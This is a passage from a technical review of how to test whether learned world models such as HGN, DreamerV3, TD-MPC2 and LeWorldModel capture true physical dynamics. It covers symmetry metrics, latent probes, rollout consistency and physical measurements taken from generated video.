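Reconstruction error was almost useless for ranking the better models. The order of the other measures is less certain, because one fifth of 119 is only about 24 models, and a correlation of 0.4 can arise by chance in a sample that small. The comparison also pools different data sets. Higgins and colleagues point out that image error depends on how complex the scenes are, so reconstruction error may look weak partly because spring models are being compared with models of other systems. It could be better at ranking models of the same system.

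### Low error with the wrong dynamics

Individual models give concrete examples of the gap. This table again lists two values each for R² and Sym, one from the network and one from the polynomial fit.

| Model and data | Reconstruction error | Extrapolation error | VPT (steps) | R² | Sym | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGN++, spring | 0.05 | 0.18 | 937 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | pass |
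| HGN++, two-body | 0.04 | 0.41 | 447 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.15 | fail |
| HGN++, spring +c | 1.63 | 2.77 | 567.5 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.03 / 0.04 | pass |
| HGN++, pendulum +c | 26.9 | 80.9 | 23 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.48 | fail |
| HGN, pendulum +c | 23.4 | 194.5 | 5.75 | 0.39 / 0.55 | 0.37 / 50.0 | fail |

The two-body model has a slightly lower reconstruction error than the spring model. Its R² is high enough to pass, so its latent state contains most of the information about where the bodies are and how they move. But it fails on Sym because its latent state does not evolve as an equivalent version of the true state would. The spring +c model passes with about 40 times the two-body model's reconstruction error. These errors come from different systems with different images, so they don't allow a fair comparison of the models, but no single error threshold would separate the passes from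 the failures.

On the pendulum +c data, the original HGN has a lower reconstruction error than HGN++ (23.4 against 26.9), but its predictions stay valid for only 5.75 steps, compared with 23 for HGN++. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore favor the model that fails sooner. Training to reconstruct familiar frames may have helped HGN over the first 60 steps. Neither model is good, since both exceed the VPT threshold well within the training length and fail the test.

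VPT and SyMetric also give conflicting results for some models. A model of the game matching pennies stayed valid for 640.5 steps, longer than the spring +c model, but failed with a Sym of 0.35 or 0.25. Higgins and colleagues checked which measure was right by using F to convert latent trajectories into true coordinates and plotting them against the real ones. The spring +c trajectories followed the real motion, while those for matching pennies and the two-body system were visibly different in form.

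### When image error was informative, and when the test was not

Image error did separate very good models from very bad ones. On the basic spring data, HGN had a reconstruction error of 25.07 and a VPT of 5.75 steps, while HGN++ had an error of 0.05 and a VPT of 937 steps. But slight changes in settings often barely affected the error, even though they determined whether a model learned the true dynamics.

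An image error can also underrate a model. The spring +c model that passed the test still produced good-looking frames after 1,000 steps, but after about 300 its predicted motion had drifted out of step with the real motion. The researchers traced this to small errors in the starting state inferred by the encoder. In this data set, the encoder also has to infer the mass, which probably explains why the timing error grew. A 1 percent error in the mass changes the frequency by about 0.5 percent. For a mass of 0.5, the spring moves through 30 radians of its cycle in 300 frames, so that error would put the prediction 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, out of step. VPT counts this drift as a failure, although the model has the right equations and only a slightly wrong constant.

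This affects the correlations too, because VPT is an image error with a threshold. R² still correlated with VPT more strongly than the image errors did, even though this shared basis might be expected to favour them. But VPT cannot settle which models have the right dynamics. It is even less reliable on chaotic systems, such as the interacting particles, because tiny errors in the starting state grow exponentially.

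The test needs true states, which are easy to get from a simulator but often unavailable for real video. The polynomial fit needs them for 100 trajectories of 60 steps, and the neural network needs at least 640 times as many. When the researchers gave the network only the small data set, it overfitted and gave one model a Sym of 0.38, while the polynomial gave the same model 0.0001. The two fits also give different R² values for HGN++ on the pendulum +c data, 0 from the network and 0.98 from the polynomial. The verdict there is the same with either fit, because Sym is about ten times the threshold in both cases.

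HGN++ passed on only 2 of the 13 data sets, both of them from springs, the simplest system, so the study has few positive examples. Its models also don't take actions as input, so controlled systems need other tests, including probes for velocity.

Botev and colleagues also compared HGN with models that do not have Hamilton's equations built in, and one of these, a Neural ODE, often gave the longest valid predictions. It learns the latent state's rate of change directly, without an energy function. When trained to predict both forward and backward in time, it had the best forward VPT on 11 of the 17 data sets. On the two-body data, its predictions stayed valid for practically the whole test rollout, while those of the two models with built-in mechanics stayed valid for about a third of it. The researchers concluded that models whose predictions stayed valid this long had probably recovered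 the true dynamics. SyMetric cannot check this for a Neural ODE, whose latent state is not divided into positions and momenta.

### An energy-like quantity that drifts

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, looked for conserved quantities in a model with no physics built in. Bao trained the world model of DreamerV3, a successor to PlaNet, on video of a frictionless pendulum with no motor torque. The training set had 204 trajectories of 120 frames, and Bao used another 52 trajectories for analysis after training.

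A conserved quantity stays constant during each trajectory but differs between trajectories. Bao therefore searched for a function C of the latent state that minimises

ratio = (average variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C)

Without the denominator, a constant such as C = 0 would score best. The search reduced the latent state to its 12 main directions of variation and considered polynomials of up to degree 4 in them, which have 1,819 terms. Many functions can score well, because if energy is conserved then so is its square. A further criterion selected the function that best generated the model's own motion when used as a Hamiltonian. The search never used the true angle, velocity or energy.

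In three separately trained models, the resulting C correlated with the pendulum's true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. These correlations alone are weak evidence of learning, because the same search in six untrained models with random weights gave correlations from 0.170 to 0.908. A random network can preserve enough information about angle and velocity for a flexible search to find something like energy.

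As a better control, Bao trained three more models on a damped pendulum that loses 17 percent of its energy per swing period. A damped pendulum always ends at rest, so it has no comparable conserved quantity, and the search found none. The variance of C within a trajectory was 20 to 27 percent of its total variance, compared with about 0.01 percent in the frictionless models.

These figures come from latent states that the model updated with a real frame at every step. In open-loop rollouts, C drifted. The model had learned an energy-like quantity from the video but did not conserve it when predicting on its own. To find out whether this affected the predictions, Bao corrected the latent state z after each step, moving it back towards the starting value C₀:

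z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C(z) / ‖∇C(z)‖²

α sets the strength of the correction, which leaves the decoder and the trained weights unchanged. At the highest strength tested, the pixel error over 50 predicted steps fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the three models. Corrections based on random polynomials usually made the predictions worse, with a median error increase of 53.9 percent.

The improvement is small, and in one of the three models it may have nothing to do with energy. In that model, 3 of 20 random polynomials did better than C across the range of strengths, and the best reduced the error by 21.9 percent. Bao also found C on the same 52 trajectories used to measure the improvement. Even in the clear cases, the improvement doesn't show how much the drift damages the dynamics, because restoring the energy does not restore the pendulum's place in its swing, and pixel error may not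 reflect the change well.

This method's advantage over SyMetric is that it finds a candidate quantity without true states, which are needed only to confirm that the quantity is energy. But it is a weaker test, because a model could conserve energy perfectly and still have the pendulum swinging at the wrong speed.

### Preventing latent states from merging

Another approach is to design a model whose rollouts cannot fail in certain ways. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) addresses predictors that gradually shrink the latent space. If each step brings latent states 1 percent closer together, the distance between them falls by only 8 percent over an 8-step training rollout, but by about 40 percent over 50 steps. The latent states for different situations then become harder to distinguish.

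LeHami has no decoder. Its encoder produces a position-like vector q from each frame, and a fixed formula estimates the momentum-like vector p from the change in q over four frames. Two neural networks supply a kinetic energy T(p) and a potential energy V(q, u), where u is the action. Each prediction then has three parts:

p_half = p − (Δt/2) · ∇V(q, u)

q_next = q + Δt · ∇T(p_half)

p_next = p_half − (Δt/2) · ∇V(q_next, u)

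This is the leapfrog method, which HGN also uses. Each line updates only q or only p, by an amount that doesn't depend on the vector being updated. Such an update can slide parts of the latent space past each other but cannot change its volume. Different latent states therefore never merge completely, whatever the networks have learned and whatever the actions are.

The guarantee holds even for random networks, so it is weaker than it sounds. The states in the data also cover only a thin surface in the latent space, which the model can squeeze while stretching other directions. Yalovetzky and colleagues therefore compared predicted latent states with encoded real ones. On the spring data, after 50 steps, the typical distance between LeHami's rollouts was 1.10 times the true distance. For two ordinary predictors with the same encoder and the same kind of latent state, it was 0.73 and 0.83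 times the true distance. Small patches of the data surface were 1.22 times their correct size with LeHami, but only 0.17 and 0.37 times with the ordinary predictors.

To test whether this made predictions more accurate, the researchers used a probe to read positions from the latent states. The table shows average errors after 50 steps for the spring and 70 for the other systems. Errors are in radians for the pendulums and the cart pole, a pole hinged to a moving cart. The last column shows results for LeWorldModel, the decoder-free model that LeHami builds on, with an encoder that receives three frames at a time.

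| System | LeHami | Simple network | Transformer | LeWorldModel, three frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.78 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Pendulum with motor | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.64 |
| Spring | 0.074 | 0.223 | 0.164 | 0.016 |
| Two-body | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Cart pole | 1.04 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

LeHami beat the simple network and the transformer on four of the five systems, although at 10 steps both beat it on the motor-driven pendulum and the cart pole. LeWorldModel has no volume guarantee, but its average errors were lower than LeHami's on all five systems (the paper's summary gives four), so a better encoder mattered more here than a guarantee against merging.

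The two-body result shows how a model can preserve volume and still learn the wrong force. The table uses frames 0.2 seconds apart. At the data set's original spacing of 0.05 seconds, LeHami's position error after 70 steps was 0.47, compared with 0.05 for the simple network. At that spacing, its 8 training steps covered only 1 to 6 percent of an orbit, so the path was almost straight and contained little information about gravity. Its rollouts spread to nearly three times as far apart as they should have been, rather than merging.

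Rollouts can also be wrong while staying the right distance apart. This happened on the pendulum with a version of LeWorldModel whose encoder receives one frame at a time. After 30 steps, its predicted velocities varied about as much as the real ones but no longer matched them. This mismatch accounted for 98 percent of its squared velocity error, so the model no longer tracked the pendulum's motion, even though it had not merged different states.

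A model with built-in energy conservation may conserve the wrong energy. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a leapfrog step to predict the motion of three bodies attracting each other by gravity. The model received true positions and momenta, so errors in reading images played no part. All 192 of its test rollouts stayed finite over 2,000 steps, while 61 of those from an ordinary network reached infinite or undefined values. But the leapfrog step approximately conserves the energy function the model has learned, which may differ from the real one. By the end, the true energy of the model's predicted states was typically off by 710 percent.

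## Testing whether internal states contain velocity and evolve correctly

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider developed a test that, unlike SyMetric, works for models that take actions and allows the latent state to have any form. Like SyMetric, it needs the true states from a simulator. The test uses probes to check whether the latent state contains the physical state, and latent rollouts to check whether it evolves correctly.

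### Recordings and probes

The test recordings have to cover many different motions. For each simulated system, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, saving the image, action and true state at every step. The actions were random but varied smoothly, with occasional strong bursts. Recordings of a skilled controller would usually cover fewer motions, because a pendulum balancing upright hardly moves.

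The researchers then froze the model, ran its encoder on the recordings and saved the latent states. For each physical quantity, they trained a probe with two hidden layers on 80 percent of the episodes and tested it on the other 20 percent. Splitting by whole episodes matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe trained on frames 50 and 52 of an episode could predict the quantity at frame 51 by memorizing its values at those two frames.

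An error in degrees per second is hard to interpret on its own, so the researchers compared it with the error of a control. They trained the control, the same kind of network, on the true state but shuffled the target values among the examples. Shuffling removes any connection between input and target, so the control can learn little more than a typical value.

scaled error = 100% × (probe's mean absolute error) / (control's mean absolute error)

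A perfect probe scores 0 percent, and one that does no better than an uninformed guess scores about 100 percent.

This control provides a scale, but it doesn't show that training put the information into the latent state. An encoder with random weights can also preserve some information about motion, as Bao's untrained pendulum models did, so running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would be a stricter comparison.

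The result also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. In *PhyLatent* (2026), a linear probe of LeWorldModel on a robot task had an R² of 0.27 with 1 percent of the training data and 0.74 with all of it. Comparisons between models therefore need the same probe and the same amount of training data.

A probe can also fail because the quantity cannot be inferred from the images. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) controls for this in a simulation of a finger pushing an object with hidden mass, drag and stiffness. It compares what probes recover from the latent states with what can be recovered from the observations. Frames of an object gliding freely are enough to recover the drag almost exactly, so if a probe cannot recover it from the latent states for those frames, the cause is not missing information in the images.

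Another choice is how many latent states the probe receives. A probe that receives two consecutive latent states can calculate velocity from the change in position, even if neither state contains velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) therefore fits separate linear probes to one frame's latent state, to a pair, and to the model's full window of frames. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's standard probe receives a single latent state, but for LeWorldModel with images they used a probe that receives three. That result measures the velocity information in the three states together, which may be more than a single state contains.

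*Frozen in a Frame* also describes a test of velocity that needs no probe. The test uses two situations with the same position but opposite velocities, so their current images are identical. The model predicts both futures without any actions, and the simulator provides the correct futures for comparison. If the model has lost the velocity, it predicts the same future for both situations.

### Rollouts in latent space

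To test the dynamics model, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider run an open-loop rollout of H steps in latent space from the start of each episode. This gives a predicted latent state ẑ_H. They also run the encoder on the real images up to step H, which gives z_H. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) is the R² between the two across all episodes:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖ẑ_H − z_H‖² / Σ‖z_H − z̄_H‖²

Here z̄_H is the average encoded state at step H. A perfect prediction gives 100 percent. The calculation doesn't require a decoder or the true states.

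If the system moves slowly, a model can get a high LRC over a few steps by predicting that nothing changes. The evaluation therefore includes a persistence baseline, calculated from true states, which predicts that the state after H steps equals the starting state. A baseline in each model's own latent space, ẑ_H = z_0, would be a closer comparison, because a latent state can change faster or slower than the physical state.

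DreamerV3's predictions are random samples, so the researchers averaged 500 rollouts from the same starting state before comparing the result with the encoded future.

Latent spaces differ in size and scale, so LRC may not be comparable between models. To check, the researchers used the probes to convert predicted latent states into physical quantities and calculated R² against the true states. This physical score had a rank correlation of 0.81 with LRC across models, systems and types of input. However, predicted latent states can drift into regions where the probe had no training data, and the probe's errors then look like errors of the dynamics model.

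### Why neither measurement is enough alone

Suppose the pendulum's rod has a different colour in each episode, and an encoder outputs only that colour. The colour never changes during an episode, so f̂ can predict it perfectly by copying it. LRC is 100 percent, although the latent state contains neither angle nor velocity.

A less extreme version is more likely in practice. LRC gives more weight to the parts of the latent state that vary more. If the angle accounts for 90 percent of the variance and the velocity for 10 percent, a model that predicts the angle perfectly but predicts the velocity no better than guessing its average still has an LRC of 90 percent.

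Probes have the opposite weakness: they measure only the encoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated both problems on CartPole, where the task is to swing the pole upright by moving the cart. They used no learned model. Their planner had the real simulator as its dynamics model, and they added random noise to one part of the system at a time:

- With noise in the transitions and the true state as the latent state, the probe score stays perfect at every noise level because the encoder has not changed. LRC falls because the predictions no longer match the encoded states.
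- With the same noise and a latent state that scrambles the true state with a fixed invertible function, a linear probe cannot fully undo the scrambling, so it underrates the encoder even without noise. Neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe responds to the noise in the transitions.
- With noise in the encoder and exact transitions, the probe scores fall. LRC falls too, because the rollout starts from a wrong state and the encoded state at the end is also wrong.

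A low LRC therefore shows that something is wrong, and the probe helps to locate the fault.

Trained models show the same pattern. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) trained decoder-free models on images and varied how many steps ahead they had to predict during training. The table shows results for one version of the method. LRC is for one second ahead (25 steps on the pendulum and 50 on CartPole), and the last column is the R² of a probe for the physical state.

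| System | Steps predicted in training | LRC | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 59.3% | 98.3% |
| Pendulum | 20 | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| CartPole | 1 | 0.0% | 38.4% |
| CartPole | 40 | 88.9% | 38.9% |

On the pendulum, both models had the same probe score, although one predicted much better. On CartPole, longer training rollouts raised LRC from 0 to 89 percent, but the probe could still recover little of the physical state from the latent state.

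Schmidt and colleagues add a retrieval check to detect latent states that are predictable only because they contain little information. To pass, the predicted latent state must be closer to the encoding of the correct future observation than to the encodings of other observations, including 512 random ones. An encoder that gives every observation nearly the same encoding fails this check. The CartPole model in the last row passed only 37 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the pendulum model trained on 20 steps.

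### Positions are easy to read, velocities are harder

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three types of world model on three systems: a pendulum, CartPole, and Reacher, a two-part arm that has to touch a target. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing images. The other two types have no decoder: TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and from predicting its own latent states, and LeWorldModel learns without rewards. They trained each type on each system from true states and, separately, from images, with four random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

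In most conditions, the scaled probe error was between 0 and 7 percent for positions, with little difference between models trained on states and on images. For velocities, it was between 3 and 22 percent, and the models trained on images were clearly worse. Their rollouts also deteriorated faster and approached the persistence baseline. On CartPole, the predictions of all three types had visibly diverged from the real path within 30 steps. Velocity errors were largest at high speeds, where they distort the next predicted position most.

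The DreamerV3 result is the most relevant to reconstruction because the model learns to reconstruct images. On CartPole, its velocity error was 9.5 percent when it trained on images and 2.3 percent when it trained on true states, so learning to reconstruct images did not ensure an accurate velocity. But TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, which have no decoder, had slightly larger errors from images (11.5 and 10.2 percent), so there is no sign that the decoder increased the error.

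The study compares dynamics with closed-loop return, the total reward a controller collects while acting in the environment, rather than with image scores. It therefore also does not establish how good DreamerV3's images were while its velocity was inaccurate, or whether models with better images had better velocities.

### Supplying the true velocity

To find out how much of the problem came from missing velocity, the researchers trained new CartPole models that received the true cart and pole velocities along with the images. In the test rollouts, these models received the velocities only at the start, so f̂ had to update them from then on. They also trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel that received one image at a time instead of three. Each cell gives LRC at 10 steps, followed by the scaled velocity error.

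| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Images | 63.8 / 9.5 | 29.6 / 11.5 | 96.7 / 10.2 |
| Images and velocity | 37.9 / 8.1 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 1.3 |
| One image | – | 27.7 / 130.6 | 79.4 / 130.4 |
| One image and velocity | – | 79.5 / 1.8 | 99.3 / 1.3 |

(DreamerV3 always receives one image per step and keeps a memory of earlier ones.)

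With only one image, the velocity error was about 130 percent, so the probe did worse than an uninformed guess. This is expected, because a single still image doesn't show velocity. LeWorldModel nevertheless had an LRC of 79.4 percent, probably because the cart and pole don't move far in 10 steps, so a latent state that contains only positions remains fairly predictable. Without the probe, a reader might have thought this model was decent.

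Adding velocity helped TD-MPC2 most, raising its LRC from 29.6 to 80.8 percent, still well below the 97.4 percent of the version trained on true states. The gap grows with the horizon. At 30 steps, TD-MPC2 with one image and the true velocity had an LRC of 5.0 percent, compared with 83.4 percent from true states, so an almost exact starting velocity was not enough to close the gap.

Adding velocity did not improve DreamerV3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say it had no effect, although their figures show LRC falling from 63.8 to 37.9 percent. They suggest the cause may be how the velocity enters the model. DreamerV3 has one component that updates the latent state from a new observation and another that predicts without one, and only the updating component received the velocity. The model's velocity error hardly changed either, so most of the added information never reached the latent state in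 a form the probe could read, possibly because the decoder can draw the current frame without it.

### Scrambling a state without losing information

Images lack velocity, and they also differ from true states because a small change in the pole's angle changes many pixels in a complicated, nonlinear way. To isolate this second difficulty, the researchers removed the images and passed the five numbers that describe the CartPole state through a fixed scrambling function. The function is invertible, so the scrambled numbers contain the same information as the originals. The researchers varied the number of layers in the function from zero to three and trained new models at each depth.

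LeWorldModel's LRC and return both declined as the number of layers increased. A planner using the model could swing up the pole with zero or one layer but not with two, the first depth with any nonlinearity. A single layer only mixes the five numbers linearly, because the nonlinear operations come between layers. The model's position error rose from about 0.5 percent with one layer to more than 1.5 percent with two, although the input still contained every number needed to calculate the position.

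The model needs both velocity information and coordinates in which the motion is easy to predict. Supplying velocity, or more frames to infer it from, doesn't guarantee that the model will learn such coordinates.

### Why a high return does not show that the dynamics are right

Models with very different LRCs can perform a task almost equally well, so task performance can't replace these tests. The TD-MPC2 model with an LRC of 5.0 percent at 30 steps had a controller return of 865 out of a maximum of about 1,000. The version trained on true states had an LRC of 83.4 percent and a return of 878.

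Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested a much larger version of TD-MPC2, with 317 million parameters, which its developers had trained on 30 control tasks at once. The rank correlation across tasks between return and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. On most tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, return was almost perfect but LRC was close to zero. Poor images cannot explain the low LRC, because this model receives true states. However, the correlation compares tasks within one model, so it does not show how well return would rank several models on the same task.

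The test recordings contain random motion, while the controllers work in a much smaller range of states, so the researchers repeated the analysis on recordings of each model's own controller. LRC was the same or lower in every case except LeWorldModel with images on Reacher, and high returns still occurred alongside poor predictions.

A controller may not need faithful dynamics. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, so an inaccurate prediction for step 30 would not affect its choice of actions. It estimates all later rewards with a learned value function and uses a learned policy to propose good actions to try.

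To see how much the dynamics model contributes, the researchers removed TD-MPC2's learned reward, value and policy components. This left the planner with only the latent dynamics and a probe, as in the pendulum search described earlier. On the pendulum and CartPole, the planner did little better than random actions with horizons of 10 steps or fewer. With longer horizons, the models trained on true states again scored about 900, matching the complete controller. The models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole.

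So the removed components had been compensating for errors in the dynamics. Some of the shortfall may come from the probe, which the researchers trained on random motion and may be less accurate near the upright position. The dynamics learned from images were still useful, since 550 is far above chance. On Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough for a return of about 950, whether the model had trained on states or images.

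The reply therefore holds for a fixed task with a trained value function, and for tasks that need little foresight. It is weaker for a new goal, because the old value function doesn't apply and the planner has to depend on the rollouts.

LeWorldModel has no reward or value components, so its planner always depends on its internal states. On CartPole, with true states as input, it had an LRC of 99.9 percent at 30 steps and a return of 757. With images as input, its return was only 151, and adding the true velocity raised it to 178. An LRC of 99.6 percent at 10 steps was evidently not enough for a swing-up, which takes longer than 30 steps.

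### Comparing a model with a lookup table

A model could also do well on familiar motion by memorising it. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2 with a procedure that finds the most similar recorded observation and continues from there. The system was a pendulum, and the models received 32 numbers instead of images. A fixed random network computed these numbers from the angle and velocity, much like the scrambling experiment on CartPole. The researchers trained 35 models, five for each of seven settings.

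They converted the predicted latent states back into the 32 observed numbers with a linear map and compared the predicted and true paths by their discrete Fréchet distance. (This distance compares two paths, unlike the distance between collections in FID and FVD.) Imagine a person on one path and a dog on the other, both free to change speed but not to turn back. The distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The score is

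1 − (total distance between predicted and true paths) / (total of the largest displacements along the true paths)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no motion scores 0.

At 10 steps, TD-MPC2 scored 0.58 in the standard setting, and the lookup procedure scored 0.28. TD-MPC2 was significantly better in six of the seven settings at 10 steps, but in only two at 5 steps. At 25 steps, it was not significantly better than predicting no motion in any setting. A real simulator with heavily altered gravity, damping and motor strength scored 0.59 at 10 steps, about the same as TD-MPC2 in the standard setting. Francisco and colleagues warn against reading this as a measure of how much of the physics the model has learned.

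The score also penalizes velocity errors only lightly. A pendulum that follows the right path at the wrong speed still scores well, so this result is stronger evidence about the shape of the motion than about its timing.

Their other test is stricter. They altered part of the latent state, which should correspond to a change in the pendulum's state, and compared the resulting change in the prediction with the change in the simulator:

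relative error = ‖predicted change − true change‖ / ‖true change‖

A prediction that did not change at all would have a relative error of 1. The standard setting had an error of 1.00 at 5 steps, 1.61 at 10 and 2.09 at 25. At 10 and 25 steps, all seven settings had errors above 1, so their predicted responses were less accurate than predicting no change.

Some of the faults may come from outside the dynamics. The altered states had higher angular velocities than random actions usually produce, and a linear map may not translate the latent state correctly. With those reservations, the results agree with Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's conclusion that TD-MPC2's short-range success is little evidence that its longer predictions are accurate. The results look worse than TD-MPC2's LRC of 83.4 percent on CartPole from true states at 30 steps, but the scrambled input may explain part of the difference,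 and the two studies also used different systems and scores.

### Training on longer predictions

Schmidt and colleagues tried to remove the faults instead of only measuring them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider are both among the authors, so the work is not an independent check of their results. In the world2vec models, f̂ predicts the rate at which the latent state changes:

ẑ_next = z + Δt · f̂(z, a)

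Training compares rollouts of 10 to 40 steps with the encoded future. One second ahead, the average LRCs over the pendulum, CartPole and Reacher were 96 and 98 percent for the two versions, 52 percent for DreamerV3 and 16 percent for TD-MPC2.

The better dynamics also made planning possible without learned rewards. The planner received example images of the goal and looked for actions that would bring the predicted latent state close to their encoding. The better version had a return of 826 on the pendulum and 895 on Reacher, but only 232 on CartPole, despite an LRC of 98 percent there. The retrieval check did show a problem on CartPole, finding the correct future only 39 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the images with scrambled positions and angles, the models did solve CartPole, though returns fell from about 850 to 700 as the scrambling increased.

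An experiment with LeWorldModel on Reacher fits less well with the idea that accurate rollouts lead to good control. One copy, trained on Schmidt and colleagues' recordings of random actions, had an LRC of 95 percent and found the correct future 86 percent of the time, but it reached only 15 percent of goals 25 steps away. Another copy, trained on the data released with LeWorldModel, had an LRC of 0 on the same test recordings but reached 82 percent of the goals.

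The researchers attribute this to the planner trying action sequences that are rare in random recordings, where the model that scored well may predict badly. LRC's usefulness depends on the recordings used to calculate it. With a simulator, an engineer can also run some of the sequences that the planner considered and rejected, and calculate LRC on those.

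## Measuring physical quantities in the predicted video

Probes and latent rollouts need a model's latent states, which many large video models don't expose. A user sends a starting image, a text description and perhaps some actions, and receives only a video. An evaluator can still measure where the objects in that video are and how they move, as with footage of a real experiment.

In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured physical quantities in videos generated by six interactive world models. They built nine scenes in the game engine Unity, ran matching actions in Unity and in the models, and compared the measurements with Unity's record of positions, velocities and events.

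### From pixels to speed and energy

The procedure for a moving object has five steps:

1. A detection network finds the object in each frame from a text description, and a tracking program links the detections into a path. Where shape matters, a segmentation network also produces a mask of the object.
2. If the camera moves, the evaluator subtracts the average shift of things that should stand still, such as lane markings.
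3. A scale factor converts pixels to metres, and the change in position between frames gives the velocity, v = (x_t − x_{t−1}) / Δt.
4. The simulator supplies the mass m, which gives the momentum mv and the kinetic energy ½m‖v‖².
5. The evaluator compares these values with the simulator's, or with the same measurements on a matched real video, and reports the differences beside the image score.

Suppose the tracker places a toy car at pixel 200 in one frame and pixel 206 in the next, while the floor markings shift by 2 pixels in the same direction. The car has moved 4 pixels relative to the floor, so at 100 pixels per metre and 25 frames per second, its speed is 1 metre per second. If the tracker is one pixel too far ahead in the second frame, the calculated speed is 25 percent too high and the kinetic energy 56 percent too high. Measured over ten frames, the same one-pixel error changes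 the speed by only 2.5 percent, but averaging over that long would blur the abrupt change in speed from a collision.

In a billiards scene, the ball ended 0.83 metres from its true final position in the video from Google's Project Genie and 0.45 metres from it in Matrix-Game 2.0's. Hu and colleagues call this close, although a standard carom table is 2.84 metres long. The average errors in momentum and energy were 26.8 and 23.3 percent of the peak values. The same procedure gave an error of 4.9 percent on Unity's own video, so most of the error came from the models. In a driving scene, Project Genie turned the car as commanded but overshot the endpoint by 9.4 metres. In Matrix-Game 2.0's videos, the car stayed parked while the camera moved past it.

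The direction of motion needs to be checked separately from the average error in optical flow. Optical flow is an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between frames. In a scene with a rolling ball, Project Genie and another model, LingBot-World, had similar average flow errors of 665 and 621 pixels. But LingBot-World's average motion pointed in the commanded direction (a cosine of 1.00), while Project Genie's pointed partly the opposite way (−0.33).

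### Liquid in a sealed bottle

Another scene shows a sealed, half-filled glass bottle. Project Genie and a model called HY-WorldPlay each generated 20 videos of it, five for each of four action sequences. HY-WorldPlay scored much better on LPIPS, at 0.300 against 0.624. This was partly because it typically drew the liquid at about half its true area, so more of the frame was static background, which it matched well. Project Genie typically drew the liquid at 1.88 times its true area, which probably displaced much of the rest of the picture too.

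Hu and colleagues also took measurements inside the liquid's mask. If A(t) is the area of the mask at time t and Ā is its average over the clip, then

area variation = (standard deviation of A) / Ā

area drift = (slope of a straight line fitted to A(t)) / Ā

A sealed liquid cannot gain or lose volume, so large values suggest that the model makes liquid appear or disappear. Sloshing also changes the visible area of real liquid a little, so the researchers compare each value with the simulator's.

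For the tilt, they take the highest mask pixel in each column and fit a straight line with slope m_t through these points. A slope of 0.1, or one pixel up for every ten across, is a tilt of 5.7 degrees. The tilt of the whole clip is

θ_rms = √(average over frames of (arctan m_t)²)

They also compare the frequencies at which the surface bobs up and down, scoring the match from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

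| Measurement (lower is better) | Project Genie | HY-WorldPlay |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.624 | 0.300 |
| Area variation above the simulator's | 0.171 | 0.015 |
| Difference in area drift, per second | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Difference in tilt | 8.9° | 9.6° |
| Difference in bobbing frequencies | 1.24 | 1.20 |

HY-WorldPlay, which had the better LPIPS, also kept the liquid's area much more stable. It had no advantage in tilt, where the gap between the models was less than one degree and the standard deviation of the tilt differences was 8 to 10 degrees. Both models matched the bobbing frequencies poorly.

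The tilt measure discards the direction of the tilt by squaring and its timing by averaging, so a surface that leans left whenever it should lean right gets a perfect score. Comparing m_t frame by frame would reveal this error. The reference is also simple, because Unity calculates the tilt and wobble from the bottle's acceleration and does not simulate a fluid. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that a model can predict pouring or splashing.

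### Filmed experiments

A real recording can replace the simulator. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 experiments for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. One shows a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Three fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice, giving 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds.

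A program marks a pixel as moving if its brightness changes by more than a threshold between frames. Three scores, each from 0 to 1, measure how well the moving regions of the real and generated videos overlap:

- Spatial overlap marks every pixel that moved at any time. It divides the number of pixels marked in both videos by the number marked in either.
- Spatiotemporal overlap does this frame by frame, so the timing matters.
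- Weighted spatial overlap uses the share of frames in which each pixel moved. It divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones.

MSE is the fourth score. A static background doesn't affect the overlaps, but they can still miss errors in motion. If a predicted pendulum starts in the wrong direction and then swings back and forth over the correct arc, its spatial and weighted overlaps are perfect over complete swings, and only its spatiotemporal overlap is low. Like MSE, the overlaps also level off as the predicted object gets farther from its true position, because two regions that don't touch score 0 however far apart they are.

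A second real take of the same experiment has a combined score of 100. In January 2025, VideoPoet scored highest of eight models, with 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, with 10.0. When given only a single frame, VideoPoet fell to 20.3 and another model, Lumiere, fell from 23.0 to 19.0, as one would expect if a single frame doesn't show velocity.

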